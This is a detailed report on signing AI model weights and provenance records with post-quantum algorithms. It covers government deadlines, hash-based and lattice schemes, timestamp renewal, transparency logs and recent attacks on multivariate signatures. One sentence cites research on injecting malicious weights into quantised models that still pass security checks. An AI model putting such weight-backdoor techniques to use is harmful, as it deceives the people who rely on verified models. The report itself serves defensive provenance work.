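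Security chips inside ordinary computers will take longer. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, requires US agencies to move device attestation to post-quantum algorithms. Most machines handle attestation with a Trusted Platform Module, a chip installed at the factory, so in many cases the agencies will have to replace the hardware. A survey by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found vendors shipping post-quantum key exchange while signatures lagged behind (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*).

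### The official deadlines

Governments are setting dates for moving their own systems to post-quantum algorithms, and vendors tend to build products that meet government requirements. No government requires AI companies to sign model weights with a post-quantum algorithm.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 in June 2026. According to Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, it gives federal agencies until 31 December 2031 to move the signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum algorithms, a year longer than they have for key exchange. Two days later, Vought, the president's budget director, instructed agencies to move everything else by 2035 and to ask for post-quantum support whenever they buy products in categories where it exists.

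In October NIST published its own plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, which means agencies may keep using them at their own risk. The 2024 draft had applied that date only to the weakest keys, such as RSA-2048. The change matters for model signing because the draft's 2030 date did not cover the default curve, P-256. NIST will disallow these algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

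Vought's instructions exclude national security systems, for which the NSA sets separate rules called CNSA 2.0. The independent researcher Robert Campbell writes in *AI Supply Chain Security* (Campbell, 2026) that these rules require signers to use ML-DSA-87 and forbid SLH-DSA. The NSA also accepts LMS and XMSS, but only for signing software and firmware.

| Date | Who | What changes |
|---|---|---|
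| 1 January 2027 | Suppliers of US national security systems | New products must comply with CNSA 2.0, on the NSA's original timetable |
| 2029 | Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | Each company's own target for completing its migration |
| After 2030 | Everyone who follows NIST's standards | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves |
| 31 December 2031 | US federal agencies | The most important systems use post-quantum signatures |
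| 2035 | US federal agencies | The remaining systems follow |
| After 2035 | Everyone who follows NIST's standards | NIST disallows RSA and elliptic curves |

Coker quotes NIST's warning that the federal deadlines "leave little margin", and they leave even less for AI records in Europe. If a provider launched a high-risk system in December 2027 and signed its documents with P-256, NIST would have disallowed the signature's algorithm two years before the ten-year retention period ended. The signature might still be genuine, but the provider would have to argue that it was, which would very probably be unnecessary with ML-DSA.

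### Proposals to sign AI models with the standards

Campbell has the most detailed plan for using these standards on AI models. It centres on a "bill of materials" whose seven parts cover the model's description, its datasets, the models it builds on, fine-tuning, the training environment, packaging, and the digests and signatures. The company signs the model with ML-DSA-65 and, during the transition, also with P-256. It adds an SLH-DSA signature to records that it has to archive for many years.

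In one worked example, a model has 110 million parameters and its weights take 440 megabytes. The ML-DSA-65 signature takes 3,309 bytes and the P-256 signature about 71. Certificates bring the bundle to 11.8 kilobytes, less than 0.003% of the model's size. The archive signature, which uses SLH-DSA-192s, adds 16,224 bytes. The bundle would be the same size for a trillion-parameter model.

In the example, Campbell hashes the files with SHA3-256, which Salter and colleagues consider strong enough only for ML-DSA-44. A more serious problem is that he lets older software check the P-256 signature alone, with "reduced transition-period assurance". Once someone breaks P-256, that software will accept a forged model. Vought describes a safer rule, under which the verifier must validate both signatures before treating the data as authentic, but software that can't check ML-DSA can't follow it. A company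 could sign with P-256 for old software, but it shouldn't rely on that signature to protect the record.

Campbell calls the threat "harvest now, forge later", after the better-known practice of storing encrypted traffic to read later. The name is slightly misleading, because a forger needs only the company's public key and doesn't need to collect anything in advance.

Nobody has tested the plan. In the preprint, Campbell leaves empirical validation to future work, and the journal version, *AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), includes no trial either. The byte counts are reliable because they follow from the standards. It is unknown whether developers would fill in seven kinds of record for each release, or whether customers would check them.

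An Internet-Draft by Sharif extends signing to a model's later life, covering the training data, full-precision weights, quantised weights and deployment. Quantised weights are a compressed copy that stores each number less precisely. Every byte differs from the original, so a signature on the original can't verify the copy. Sharif cites research that reports an 88.7% success rate for injecting malicious weights into quantised models that still pass all the standard security checks. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months, so this proposal is also at an early stage.

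### One assumption behind every record

The main objection to using ML-DSA for everything is that if someone broke structured lattices, a company's releases, certificates, hardware reports and log entries would all fail together, leaving it no independent evidence. Anthropic's November result makes ML-DSA-87 a smaller step up from ML-DSA-44 than it seemed when the NSA chose it for CNSA 2.0, but it does not break structured lattices.

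Size is a weaker objection here. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, lists GPS and radio messages between vehicles as uses where larger keys and signatures may cause problems. According to a slide in OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026), post-quantum signatures are 45 to 65 times the size of classical ones. That increase is a problem for a log with millions of entries but negligible for a model release.

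Wide use attracts attackers, and a government that found a break might keep it secret. But wide use also attracts thousands of researchers who would publish one, so users of ML-DSA would probably learn of a weakness sooner than users of a scheme that few people study. The security of hash-based signatures does not depend on lattice problems being hard.

### One-time signatures and hash trees

The simplest hash-based signature, which Leslie Lamport published in 1979, can sign only one document. Suppose digests are four bits long. The signer generates eight random secret values, two for each bit position, one for 0 and one for 1. The public key is the list of their hashes. To sign the digest 1010, the signer reveals the "1" values for the first and third positions and the "0" values for the second and fourth. The verifier hashes these four values and compares the results with the public key.

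Forging a signature on 1011 requires the "1" value for the last position. Only that value's hash is public, and nobody can reverse a good hash function.

Suppose the signer reuses the key for the digest 0110. Both values for each of the first two positions are now public, so anyone can forge signatures for 0010 and 1110. Each further signature exposes more values, until a forger can sign almost anything.

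With 256-bit digests, a Lamport signature takes 8,192 bytes and its public key takes twice that. LMS and XMSS use the more compact Winternitz scheme, which treats the digest as 64 digits from 0 to 15. For each digit, the signer hashes a secret value 15 times and publishes the result. To sign a 9, the signer reveals the value after nine hashes, and the verifier hashes it six more times to reach the published value.

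Anyone could hash the revealed value once more and turn the 9 into a 10. So the signer also signs three check digits, which encode a total that falls whenever a message digit rises. A forger who raised a message digit would then have to run a check chain backwards. The signature holds 67 values, or 2,144 bytes. That is smaller than a Lamport signature, but reusing a key does more damage than in Lamport's scheme. At the usual sizes, a second signature with the same key leaves no reasonable security.

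A one-time key is of little use by itself, and in the late 1970s Ralph Merkle worked out how to combine many of them. The signer creates, say, 1,024 one-time keys, hashes each public key, and then hashes the digests in pairs, which gives 512, then 256, and so on until one is left. This last digest, the root of the tree, is the main part of the public key. Each signature consists of a one-time signature, its position in the tree, and the ten neighbouring digests needed to recompute the path to the root. The verifier recomputes the path and checks that it ends at the published root.

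An XMSS signature from such a tree takes 2,500 bytes, and the public key takes less than 70. LMS can produce smaller signatures by doing more hashing. For a tree of the same size, its smallest signatures take 1,452 bytes, less than those of any version of ML-DSA. A company that signs one model release a month would take 85 years to use all the tree's signatures.

### Why these schemes need the weakest assumption

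Every signature on a model depends on the soundness of the hash function that makes the digest. Hash-based schemes need no other assumption. ML-DSA also needs structured lattice problems to be hard, and UOV also needs the oil subspace to stay hidden.

Hash functions also tend to fail slowly and in public. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers intended, but two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest did not appear until 2017. Even now nobody can find a file that matches a SHA-1 digest chosen by someone else, which is closer to what a forger of one-time signatures would have to do. HAWK, by contrast, lost its place in NIST's competition because of a single result. If SHA-256 weakens, a company can switch to another hash function and keep the rest of the design.

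### SLH-DSA, which needs no counter

A signer who uses a hash tree has to keep track of which one-time keys have been used. SLH-DSA avoids this by having so many keys that the signer can choose one more or less at random. The smallest version, SLH-DSA-128s, has 2⁶³ keys to choose from, about nine billion billion.

Nobody could compute a tree of that size, so SLH-DSA stacks seven layers of small trees, each with 512 one-time keys. The public key contains only the root of the top tree. A one-time key in the top tree signs the root of a tree in the next layer, and so on down. The signer keeps a short secret seed and uses it to regenerate the seven trees needed for the chosen place. At the bottom, a different kind of key signs the manifest. This key can safely be used a few times, in case the random choice lands on the same place twice.

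The signature takes 7,856 bytes because it has to contain all seven one-time signatures and their paths. The signer also has to rebuild seven trees of 512 keys, and each key has 35 chains of 15 hashes, so one signature takes about 1.9 million hashes. The verifier needs only a couple of thousand.

Stronger versions of SLH-DSA have larger signatures. SLH-DSA-192s signatures take 16,224 bytes, and versions that sign faster take up to 49,856. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists an April 2026 draft, SP 800-230, that adds SLH-DSA versions for keys that sign a limited number of documents. The existing versions allow 2⁶⁴ signatures per key, far more than any developer could use, and a lower limit permits a smaller structure and shorter signatures. The new versions would suit model developers very well once NIST finishes them.

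Vought calls SLH-DSA a "robust fallback" in case lattice-based cryptography is broken. He says SLH-DSA signatures take tens of kilobytes and ML-DSA signatures take one to two kilobytes, but the smallest version of SLH-DSA has shorter signatures than he says, and every version of ML-DSA has longer ones.

### LMS and XMSS, which need one

LMS and XMSS signatures are much shorter than those of SLH-DSA, but the signer must keep an accurate count of the one-time keys it has used. If an engineer restores a signing server on Monday from Friday's backup, the counter returns to its Friday value, and the next signature reuses a key that has already signed something else.

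For this reason NIST requires signers to generate LMS and XMSS keys inside a hardware module and never export them. This prevents the module from restoring an old copy of the key, but it also prevents the company from keeping a spare. If the module fails, nobody can sign with that key again. Earlier signatures remain valid because checking them takes only the public key, so for provenance records the loss is more a nuisance than a disaster. A company can prepare two modules at the start, each with its own tree, and publish both roots.

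SLH-DSA has no such restriction, so the company can keep copies of the secret key in two vaults. However, each copy gives a departing employee another opportunity to steal the key.

### Why a few signatures a year are easy

Most of the usual complaints about hash-based signatures come from people who sign a lot. A web server that signs thousands of connections a second can't compute nearly two million hashes for each one, and its visitors don't want to download an extra 7,856 bytes per connection. But a company that releases a model every few weeks can easily wait a second for a signature and store 16 kilobytes next to the weights.

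Record-keeping gets easier too. With LMS or XMSS, two employees could take the module out of a safe, sign the release and write the one-time key's number in a logbook. Each signature also includes that number, so outsiders can check the company's published records for repeats. They would learn of a mistake only after it happened, but they could then treat later signatures under the same public key with suspicion.

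For a company that already signs with ML-DSA, adding SLH-DSA creates so little overhead that the two camps hardly need to disagree about releases. This is harder for companies that sell to the military, because the NSA doesn't accept SLH-DSA. For such systems, Campbell proposes using ML-DSA-87 for the archive too and signing the records again at intervals. LMS might be another option, since the NSA accepts it for software and a signed list of weight files resembles a software release, but the NSA's lawyers would have to decide whether it qualifies.

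Hash-based signatures are a poor fit for the step-by-step training chain. With 100,000 entries, the SLH-DSA-128s signatures alone would take almost 800 megabytes, and the signing program would have to compute 1.9 million hashes per entry while the training run waits or moves ahead. LMS and XMSS are fast and compact enough, but they would be dangerous here because the trainer controls the computers. The trainer could save a copy of the signing program, let it sign an entry, then restore the copy and have it sign a different entry with the same one-time key. After a few repeats, the trainer could forge entries at will. ML-DSA has no counter to rewind, and it is the only finished standard that fits the chain well.

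## The case for renewing records instead of relying on one algorithm

Nobody can know in 2026 whether ML-DSA, SLH-DSA or UOV will still be secure in 2046. Some archive designers therefore assume that every signature has what Trail of Bits calls "an invisible expiration date", and they arrange for someone to protect the record again before then.

Recent news supports the case for renewing records. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) gave more detail on the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. Each company had made its own independently while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there all along. NIST's post-quantum standards don't share them, and both companies have moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. But according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research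 is a reason to pay attention*, the company's lattice result left it somewhat less sure of the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of those standards, in the long run.

### How a trusted timestamp works

A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from an outside organisation, called a timestamp authority, that a particular digest existed at a particular time. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, defines the usual format. The company hashes its record and sends only the digest. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the digest and the time together, and returns the result. Since the authority never sees the record, the company can timestamp confidential training logs.

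With a timestamp from the day of signing, the company's signature algorithm only has to be secure on that day. A scheme broken in 2030 would still protect records signed and timestamped before then, which removes much of the risk in choosing a young scheme such as MAYO. A timestamp also exposes backdated records, but it doesn't expose a company that timestamped two contradictory accounts in 2026 and later produced only the convenient one.

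The timestamping authority's own signature also weakens over time. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, published as RFC 4998 (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), describes a remedy for documents that archives may have to keep for 30 years or more. Before the authority's algorithm weakens, the holder of the record gets a new timestamp that covers the old one. The timestamps and the data needed to check them form an evidence record.

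If only the authority's signature is at risk, the holder renews the record by hashing the old timestamp and having that digest stamped, without accessing the archived files. If the hash function is at risk, the holder must rehash the files and all the earlier timestamps with a stronger function and have the new digest stamped.

Renewal takes few resources even for a large archive. The holder can arrange the digests of 10,000 records in a hash tree, like the one in XMSS, and have only the root timestamped. The proof for each record then needs only the shared timestamp and about 14 neighbouring digests, which take up 448 bytes with SHA-256. The holder can later delete one record without invalidating the proofs for the others.

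### One record from 2026 to 2046

Suppose a company releases a model in 2026 and signs its manifest with the elliptic curve P-384. Suppose also that quantum computers break elliptic curves and RSA in 2033, and that in 2041 somebody learns how to construct a file that matches any given SHA-256 digest. The company doesn't know these dates in advance, but it renews the record before each one.

| Year | What the company does | What it adds to its archive |
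|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Hashes the weights, manifest and signature with SHA-256. An authority that uses RSA stamps the digest. | The files, the signature, the company's certificate, the first timestamp, and the authority's certificates and revocation lists |
| 2029 | Hashes the first timestamp with SHA-256. An authority that uses ML-DSA stamps the digest. | The second timestamp, with its certificates and revocation lists |
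| 2038 | Hashes the files and both timestamps again with SHA3-512. An authority that uses a SHA-3 version of SLH-DSA stamps the digest. | The third timestamp, with its certificates and revocation lists |

In 2046 a court starts with the third timestamp, whose algorithms are still secure. It shows that the files and the first two timestamps existed in 2038. ML-DSA and SHA-256 were both secure then, so the second timestamp is genuine and shows that the first existed in 2029. RSA was secure in 2029, so the first timestamp is also genuine and shows that the company's signature existed in 2026. Nobody could forge a P-384 signature in 2026, so the court can accept it, even though anyone with a quantum computer could forge one by 2046.

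The court also has to know when each algorithm failed. Gondrom and colleagues let the archive store a list of such dates, with entries like "SHA1 valid until 2010". No timestamp protects that list, so the court needs to confirm the dates from another source.

If the company skips the 2029 renewal, the record stops being reliable evidence in 2033, because anyone who computes the RSA authority's secret key can then stamp a forged record with a 2026 date. A new timestamp in 2034 would prove only that the record existed in 2034, by which time it could have been forged.

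If the company skips the 2038 renewal, then from 2041 onwards a forger can make a different manifest that matches the digest in the 2026 timestamp. A milder break, where someone can make two new files with the same digest but can't match an existing one, would do much less harm to a record already in the archive. But RFC 4998 doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of break, and a strict court would reject the record either way.

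The 2038 renewal is also the reason to keep the weights, because they need to be hashed again. A company that archived only the manifest and the signature could still renew the proof that the manifest existed. But the manifest identifies the weights by their SHA-256 digests, and after 2041 a forger could make a different weight file that matches one of them. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model again takes only minutes if somebody still has it.

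### What a public log adds

A transparency log gives similar proof of date. Rekor, Sigstore's log, arranges its entries in a hash tree, and its signed checkpoint contains the tree's root, so changing an old entry would change the root. In a log with a billion entries, proving that one entry belongs to the tree takes about 30 digests, or less than a kilobyte.

Anyone with a trustworthy copy of a root from 2027 could check in 2046, by hashing alone, that a record existed by 2027. This works even if every signature algorithm from 2027 has been broken by then, as long as the hash function remains secure. In 1995 the company Surety began printing such a digest in *The New York Times* every week, so a forger would have had to alter newspapers in libraries. A public log is also better than a private timestamp at exposing a company that prepares two contradictory accounts, because anyone watching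 the log can see both entries.

Few verifiers keep old roots, though. Most trust the checkpoint that comes with the model because the log signed it, which is why Hayden-IO worried about forged log signatures. Outside organisations called witnesses are supposed to stop anyone from showing different users different versions of the log. They check that the log only ever grows, then sign its checkpoints, but a quantum computer could forge their signatures too.

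Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum*, by a Google team that builds log software, describes another danger, in which an attacker forges a checkpoint that contradicts the real ones and users can't tell whether the log's operator cheated. A defendant trying to discredit a genuine record in court might find this attack more useful than forging a new record.

Older versions of Rekor also attach a signed time to every entry, but the new version doesn't, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. A signer therefore needs a separate timestamp from an RFC 3161 authority, and one of NVIDIA's projects won't sign through the new log unless an authority is available. An archive that relies on the new version has to renew both the log's checkpoint and the authority's timestamp.

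The log's operator, or at least its data, also has to last. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the project will periodically start a new log and freeze the old one. Nobody adds to a frozen log, so its final checkpoint keeps its original signature. A single post-quantum timestamp on that checkpoint would protect every entry in the log, but a company could use it only if it had saved the path from its own entry to the final root while the log's contents were still online. It would be simpler for the company to put its whole signature bundle into its own evidence record on the day of signing.

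### How far the logs have got

The software for post-quantum logs largely exists. Transparency.dev reports that Tessera, a widely used toolkit for building logs, now accepts ML-DSA keys, and that the team's test witnesses return ML-DSA-44 signatures. Some logs built with Tessera already publish checkpoints signed with ML-DSA. The team intends to eventually deprecate every other signature type, and Google's target for the wider change is 2029.

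Sigstore's public service is further behind. It will keep the older Rekor log as the default "for the foreseeable future", although signers can choose the new one. Hayden-IO's proposal to sign the new log's checkpoints twice is still on the project's to-do list, and nobody is assigned to it.

Under that proposal, verifiers would trust only post-quantum signatures on files after the agreed cut-off point in the log. But Hayden-IO also expects the public log to refuse entries with post-quantum signatures because they are too large. Unless that changes, nobody could add a trustworthy new entry to the public log after the cut-off. Blauzvern has since described a new entry format intended to solve the storage problem, as part of the redesign around the log.

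Signing the log twice adds almost no burden for a model developer. In Conner's prototype, which uses the larger ML-DSA-87, the bundle grows from about 6.5 to 16.9 kilobytes. Conner calls this "PQC monitoring" rather than "PQC signing" because it detects forgeries but doesn't prevent them.

A company that signs a model in December 2026 can look for a timestamp authority that uses ML-DSA instead of waiting for Sigstore. The file format for such timestamps already exists. If the company finds one, it can have its bundle stamped while elliptic-curve signatures still provide some assurance.

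### Signing twice

A dual signature also avoids relying on one algorithm. The signer signs the record with two algorithms, and the verifier accepts it only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both algorithms. The usual proposal combines an elliptic-curve signature with ML-DSA.

The obvious reason to renew records is that somebody might find a mathematical attack on ML-DSA, as researchers did with HAWK. In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (June 2026), Bernstein argues that software bugs are the more pressing danger. He counts at least four announced vulnerabilities in software for ML-DSA and its earlier versions. One was in both of the designers' official implementations, and two were in a library that its makers had advertised as formally verified.

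Bernstein shows how bad such a bug can be. He made two small changes to ML-DSA software, each resembling a mistake programmers have made before. The altered programs still worked with correct ones and passed the usual tests. In both cases, an attacker with the public key and a few signatures needed one second on a laptop to gain the ability to forge signatures on any message.

Bernstein also draws on a 2021 study of eight cryptographic libraries, which found 1.187 published vulnerabilities for every thousand lines of code added to OpenSSL. At that rate, 3,000 new lines would bring three or four vulnerabilities, about one of them severe. Across three of the libraries, a vulnerability remained exploitable for five years on average. From such evidence, he estimates how many keys attackers could break in each year from 2027 to 2039. He concludes that far fewer keys will be breakable if they combine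 Ed25519 and ML-DSA than if they use ML-DSA alone, and that this will remain true for years after the first quantum attack.

The main objections to combining elliptic-curve and post-quantum signatures are delay and complexity. Bernstein quotes one engineer as saying that the combination "makes no sense to me anymore and will only slow us down", and the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have also argued for using post-quantum algorithms alone. Elliptic-curve software also has bugs. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in the handling of Ed25519 that let an attacker with a single stolen login token obtain a Sigstore certificate that never expired. But if verifiers require both signatures, a flaw in one isn't enough to forge a record.

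Bernstein is persuasive about bugs, and the extra signature adds little overhead. But his estimate counts keys across the whole internet. Early quantum computers will be slow and scarce, so nobody will bother to attack most dual keys for years. The signing key of a leading AI developer is a much more likely target. The paper also came out six months before the December disclosures. If Valsorda is right that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, Ed25519 may already add little protection as the second signature.

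For a record that must last 20 years, ML-DSA with SLH-DSA is the better pair. They use different code and, as CIRG advises, different mathematics, and no known quantum attack threatens either in practice.

Every dual signature needs a rule that stops an attacker from removing one half. In 2025 Sigstore's developers were still asking how to do this, and whether the two signatures should share a bundle. One solution would build on the fixed algorithm combinations that Trail of Bits helped introduce. If one approved combination were ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, and the verifier's settings required it, a file with only one signature would fail verification. A court in 2046 won't have the verifier's settings from 2026, so the company should also publish a timestamped statement that all its records carry both signatures.

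Dual signatures give a company more time to renew its records, but they don't replace renewal. If somebody suddenly breaks ML-DSA in 2035, the SLH-DSA signature still proves that the record is genuine while the company gets new timestamps. Gondrom and colleagues recommend that archives take the same precaution with the timestamps themselves, by keeping at least two evidence records for the same files, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature algorithms.

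### Where renewal can fail

Archives have to renew records before the old algorithm fails, and the failure may be secret. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses "in recent months" and consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. Since two companies made such discoveries separately, a third party may have made one earlier and kept quiet. An archive that waits for a public warning could give a forged record a new timestamp, which would make it look genuine.

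If a company gets a new ML-DSA timestamp every year and ML-DSA breaks in 2035, all those timestamps fail together. Annual renewal protects against the theft of one authority's key, but only a timestamp based on different mathematics protects against a broken algorithm. A second evidence record that uses such a timestamp is therefore worth having from the first day.

The procedure also requires attention, which may be its main drawback. Software is available, since Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents functions for both kinds of renewal. But somebody has to follow the news about cryptography, or the archive has to renew on a fixed schedule. Gondrom and colleagues leave this job to the archive service or the owner of the data, who has to watch only the newest timestamp after each renewal. Still, a task that comes up once or twice a decade is easy to forget after staff leave.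 National archives and banks are used to such duties, but most AI developers have existed for less time than their records have to last.

A developer may also prefer to let a record lapse. If the record of a 2026 training run would help an injured customer in 2040, the developer benefits when that record no longer proves anything. Customers and regulators who expect to rely on the record should keep and renew their own copies.

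Renewal doesn't require the signer's secret key, so anyone with the evidence record can renew it by sending a digest to an authority. They need the files only when the hash function has to change, so a small organisation could look after the evidence for a model it has no room to store.

### If the developer closes

A developer's closure is therefore less damaging than it seems, provided someone else already has the record. Before closing, the company should copy its proofs from the log, get fresh timestamps from two authorities, and leave copies of everything, including the weights, with an archive or a regulator. Bankruptcy rarely leaves time for that, so depositing the copies when the model is released is safer.

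Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to decide how a high-risk system's documentation will remain available to the authorities for the full ten-year retention period if the provider goes bankrupt or stops operating. It doesn't require anyone to renew the signatures and timestamps, so a regulator could end up with a complete file that it can no longer authenticate.

After a company closes, a buyer or former employee might also get hold of its signing key and sign records with old dates. Keyless signing leaves no secret key behind, but whoever acquires the company's internet domain may be able to log in under its name. In both cases, the forger can't get a genuine timestamp or log entry from before the closure. A court could reject any record that lacks one, but it would also have to reject the company's genuine records if nobody had timestamped or logged them before the company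 closed.

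## How far the security of multivariate signatures can be trusted

Timestamps and second signatures limit the damage if a signature scheme fails, but a company considering UOV also needs to know how likely that is. No published attack comes close to forging a signature at the parameter sizes UOV's designers propose. But since May 2025, researchers have reduced the estimated computation needed to find the secret oil subspace so much that three of UOV's four parameter sets fall short of their claimed security categories. Schemes built on UOV to have smaller keys have mostly fared worse.

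### Relatives that broke

UOV's extra vinegar variables still stop the attack that Kipnis and Shamir used in 1998 to break Patarin's balanced scheme. In MAYO's third-round specification, Beullens and colleagues estimate that this attack would take at least 2²⁶³ bit operations against every parameter set.

After 1999, designers spent two decades trying to shrink the public key, and much of what they added helped attackers. LUOV, a candidate in NIST's first competition, restricted the key's coefficients to 0 and 1 while the signature used a much larger field. Ding and others exploited this, and by 2021 they could forge a LUOV signature in 210 minutes. Rainbow stacked oil and vinegar in two layers. In 2022 Beullens used the layers to recover a secret key for the smallest parameters in Rainbow's second-round submission, in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

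More recent variants have had similar trouble. Ikematsu (2024), in *New security analysis for UOV-based signature candidates with small public key size*, showed that an earlier attack on Rainbow also applied to MAYO, QR-UOV and VOX, and that it affected every VOX parameter set. MAYO's designers chose new parameter sizes for the second round that block it. Three variants of MQ-Sign saved space by leaving most coefficients out of some polynomials, and *Practical Challenges of UOV-based Signature Schemes*, a thesis from the University of Regensburg, includes a fast key-recovery attack on two of them. The first version of PROV had a security proof, but its signatures leaked a small part of the secret key, from which an attacker could work out the rest in at most eight seconds.

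Plain UOV survived these attacks because each one exploited something that a descendant had added or changed. This history therefore gives more reason to doubt MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA than to doubt UOV.

### The attacks that reached UOV itself

UOV, MAYO and second-round SNOVA use fields of 16 or 256 elements, in which any number added to itself gives zero. The cross term P′(x, x) equals 2P(x), so it is zero for every x, whereas modulo 7 it usually isn't. Ran (2025), in *Wedges, oil, and vinegar*, uses this property in a key-recovery attack now known as the wedge attack. It lowers the estimated security of uov-Ip by 4 bits, uov-III by 11 and uov-V by 20, but doesn't affect the remaining set, uov-Is.

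Changing the field doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Security Analysis on UOV Families with Odd Characteristics* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack to fields with an odd number of elements. The extended attack works against all twelve recommended QR-UOV parameter sets, but it needs at least as much computation as known attacks.

The lowest estimates for UOV come from Furue and Ikematsu (2026), *Key Recovery Attacks on UOV Using pˡ-truncated Polynomial Rings*. Their attacks combine the same field arithmetic with the older idea of looking for more than one oil vector at a time.

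The claims in *Cryptanalysis on UOV and its Variants* (Furue, 2026) have changed since the paper appeared. In February, Furue told NIST's mailing list that the method weakened uov-Ip, uov-III, uov-V and the SNOVA parameter sets that use 2 × 2 matrices, but gained nothing against MAYO or QR-UOV. The abstract of the 8 June version claims results only against UOV, so the SNOVA estimates are best treated as withdrawn.

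In a later paper, Ikematsu and Furue suggest why. They explain that Ran's attack fails once there are at least twice as many vinegar variables as equations, and that their own earlier method has a similar problem. SNOVA has as many matrix equations as oil variables, and its category 1 set of this type has 37 vinegar variables and 17 oil variables, counted in matrices.

UOV's designers, Ding and colleagues, argued in an August reply that the new estimates leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, and that uov-Ip, uov-Is and uov-III are secure enough once it is included. They don't make the same claim for uov-V, but their fallback parameter sets raise its number of variables from 244 to 250.

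The memory argument has merit because NIST's benchmark, a brute-force search for an AES key, needs hardly any memory, while these attacks have to work on one enormous matrix. But a company that relied on this argument for a fifteen-year record would be assuming that nobody will find a version of the attacks that needs less memory. The fallback sets are the safer choice, and they need only a few more vinegar variables.

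### What the MAYO team changed

The wedge attack did more damage to MAYO2, the second of MAYO's two category 1 sets, reducing the work needed to recover a second-round key to 2¹¹² bit operations, against a target of 2¹⁴³. Beullens and colleagues argue that the attack is less dangerous than this number suggests, because the attacker has to carry out 2⁴⁹ huge matrix calculations one after another, and extra machines can't shorten the sequence. Even a machine that finished each calculation in 0.02 milliseconds, less time than an honest signer needs to sign, would take 357 years. Grover's algorithm poses little threat to AES-128 because its steps must also run one after another.

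This is a fair point about the attack as published, but somebody might find a version that runs in parallel. The team changed MAYO2 anyway, which made signatures 28% longer and public keys 40% smaller.

The late increase from 82 to 86 variables was a response to a different attack, found by Lars Ran and Simon-Philipp Merz. Beullens and colleagues describe it as a key-recovery attack on "UOV-like public keys" that applies more broadly than the wedge attack. Their security analysis leaves it out because they hadn't seen the technical details when they submitted. They expected it to become public "relatively soon", but no paper on it seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Until one does, outsiders can't check whether 86 variables are enough, or how the attack affects UOV, whose public keys have the same form.

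Forging signatures without the secret key has also become easier. In August 2026, three research teams independently told MAYO's designers about a faster forgery method that each had found with AI. The method worked because second-round MAYO used the same equations for every document. It reduced the computation needed for a forgery by a factor of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) for MAYO1 and up to 2²⁴ for MAYO5, which put MAYO slightly below its security targets. The linear terms that the designers added for the third round block this method.

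Other researchers have been improving the general methods for solving quadratic equations. In May, *Complexity estimates for underdetermined MQ systems* (Furue, 2026) reported that a new algorithm reduced the work needed to forge a MAYO1 signature from 2¹⁵⁶ to 2¹⁴⁵. The MAYO team slightly enlarged the MAYO1 parameter set and now estimates 2¹⁵⁰. Its estimate for the new MAYO2 is 2¹⁴⁵, only four times the category 1 benchmark, although the team believes that the method understates the real work required. Systems with more variables than equations, which MAYO and QR-UOV rely on, are still being actively studied, and *Pseudo-Oil Subspaces and the Geometry of Underdetermined MQ Problems* (Ostuzzi, 2026) presents another new algorithm for them.

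MAYO also has a security proof, but it covers only signers who issue few signatures. Signing attempts occasionally fail, and the retries leak a tiny amount of information about the secret. For MAYO3 and MAYO5, the proof gives a meaningful guarantee if the attacker has seen fewer than 2,048 signatures. For MAYO1 and MAYO2, the limit is so low that the proof gives essentially no guarantee in practice. UOV leaks more because its attempts fail more often.

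Beullens and colleagues note that decades of research have produced no efficient attack that uses this leak. A company that signs one release a month could use a MAYO3 key for 170 years before reaching the limit. A training chain with 100,000 signatures would pass it almost at once, so its security would depend on the absence of known attacks.

### SNOVA and QR-UOV

Ran's first announcement of the wedge attack, in May 2025, also included estimates for SNOVA. Ran retracted them six weeks later in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (2025), after Ray Perlner and Maxime Bros of NIST pointed out that SNOVA's equations are not generic and might not behave as the method assumed.

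Perlner, Bros and five colleagues then found that this structure helps the attacker. Le and colleagues use SNOVA's matrix blocks to rule out the false solutions that defeat the general version of Ran's attack. Their attack breaks six of the eleven second-round parameter sets and improves on the best earlier result for two more. For one category 5 set, the estimate fell from 310 bits to 181. The gains are largest for the sets with 5 × 5 matrices, where SNOVA saves the most space.

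The SNOVA team replied in the mailing-list thread that Le (2026) had opened with *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, saying that it had reached the same conclusions independently. It proposed restoring the affected parameter sets by adding a few vinegar variables, and maintained that its preferred sets, with 4 × 4 matrices, withstand every attack considered.

In August, Ikematsu and Furue found a way around the limit on vinegar variables and estimated that breaking the 2 × 2 category 1 set takes 2¹⁰³ operations, the same figure as for Le and colleagues' attack. *Revisiting the Wedge Attack on UOV problem* (Ding, Li and Tao, 2026) also extends the wedge attack and applies it to SNOVA. The SNOVA team's move to odd-sized fields may improve security, but any estimates for the new sets will be only months old when the third round ends.

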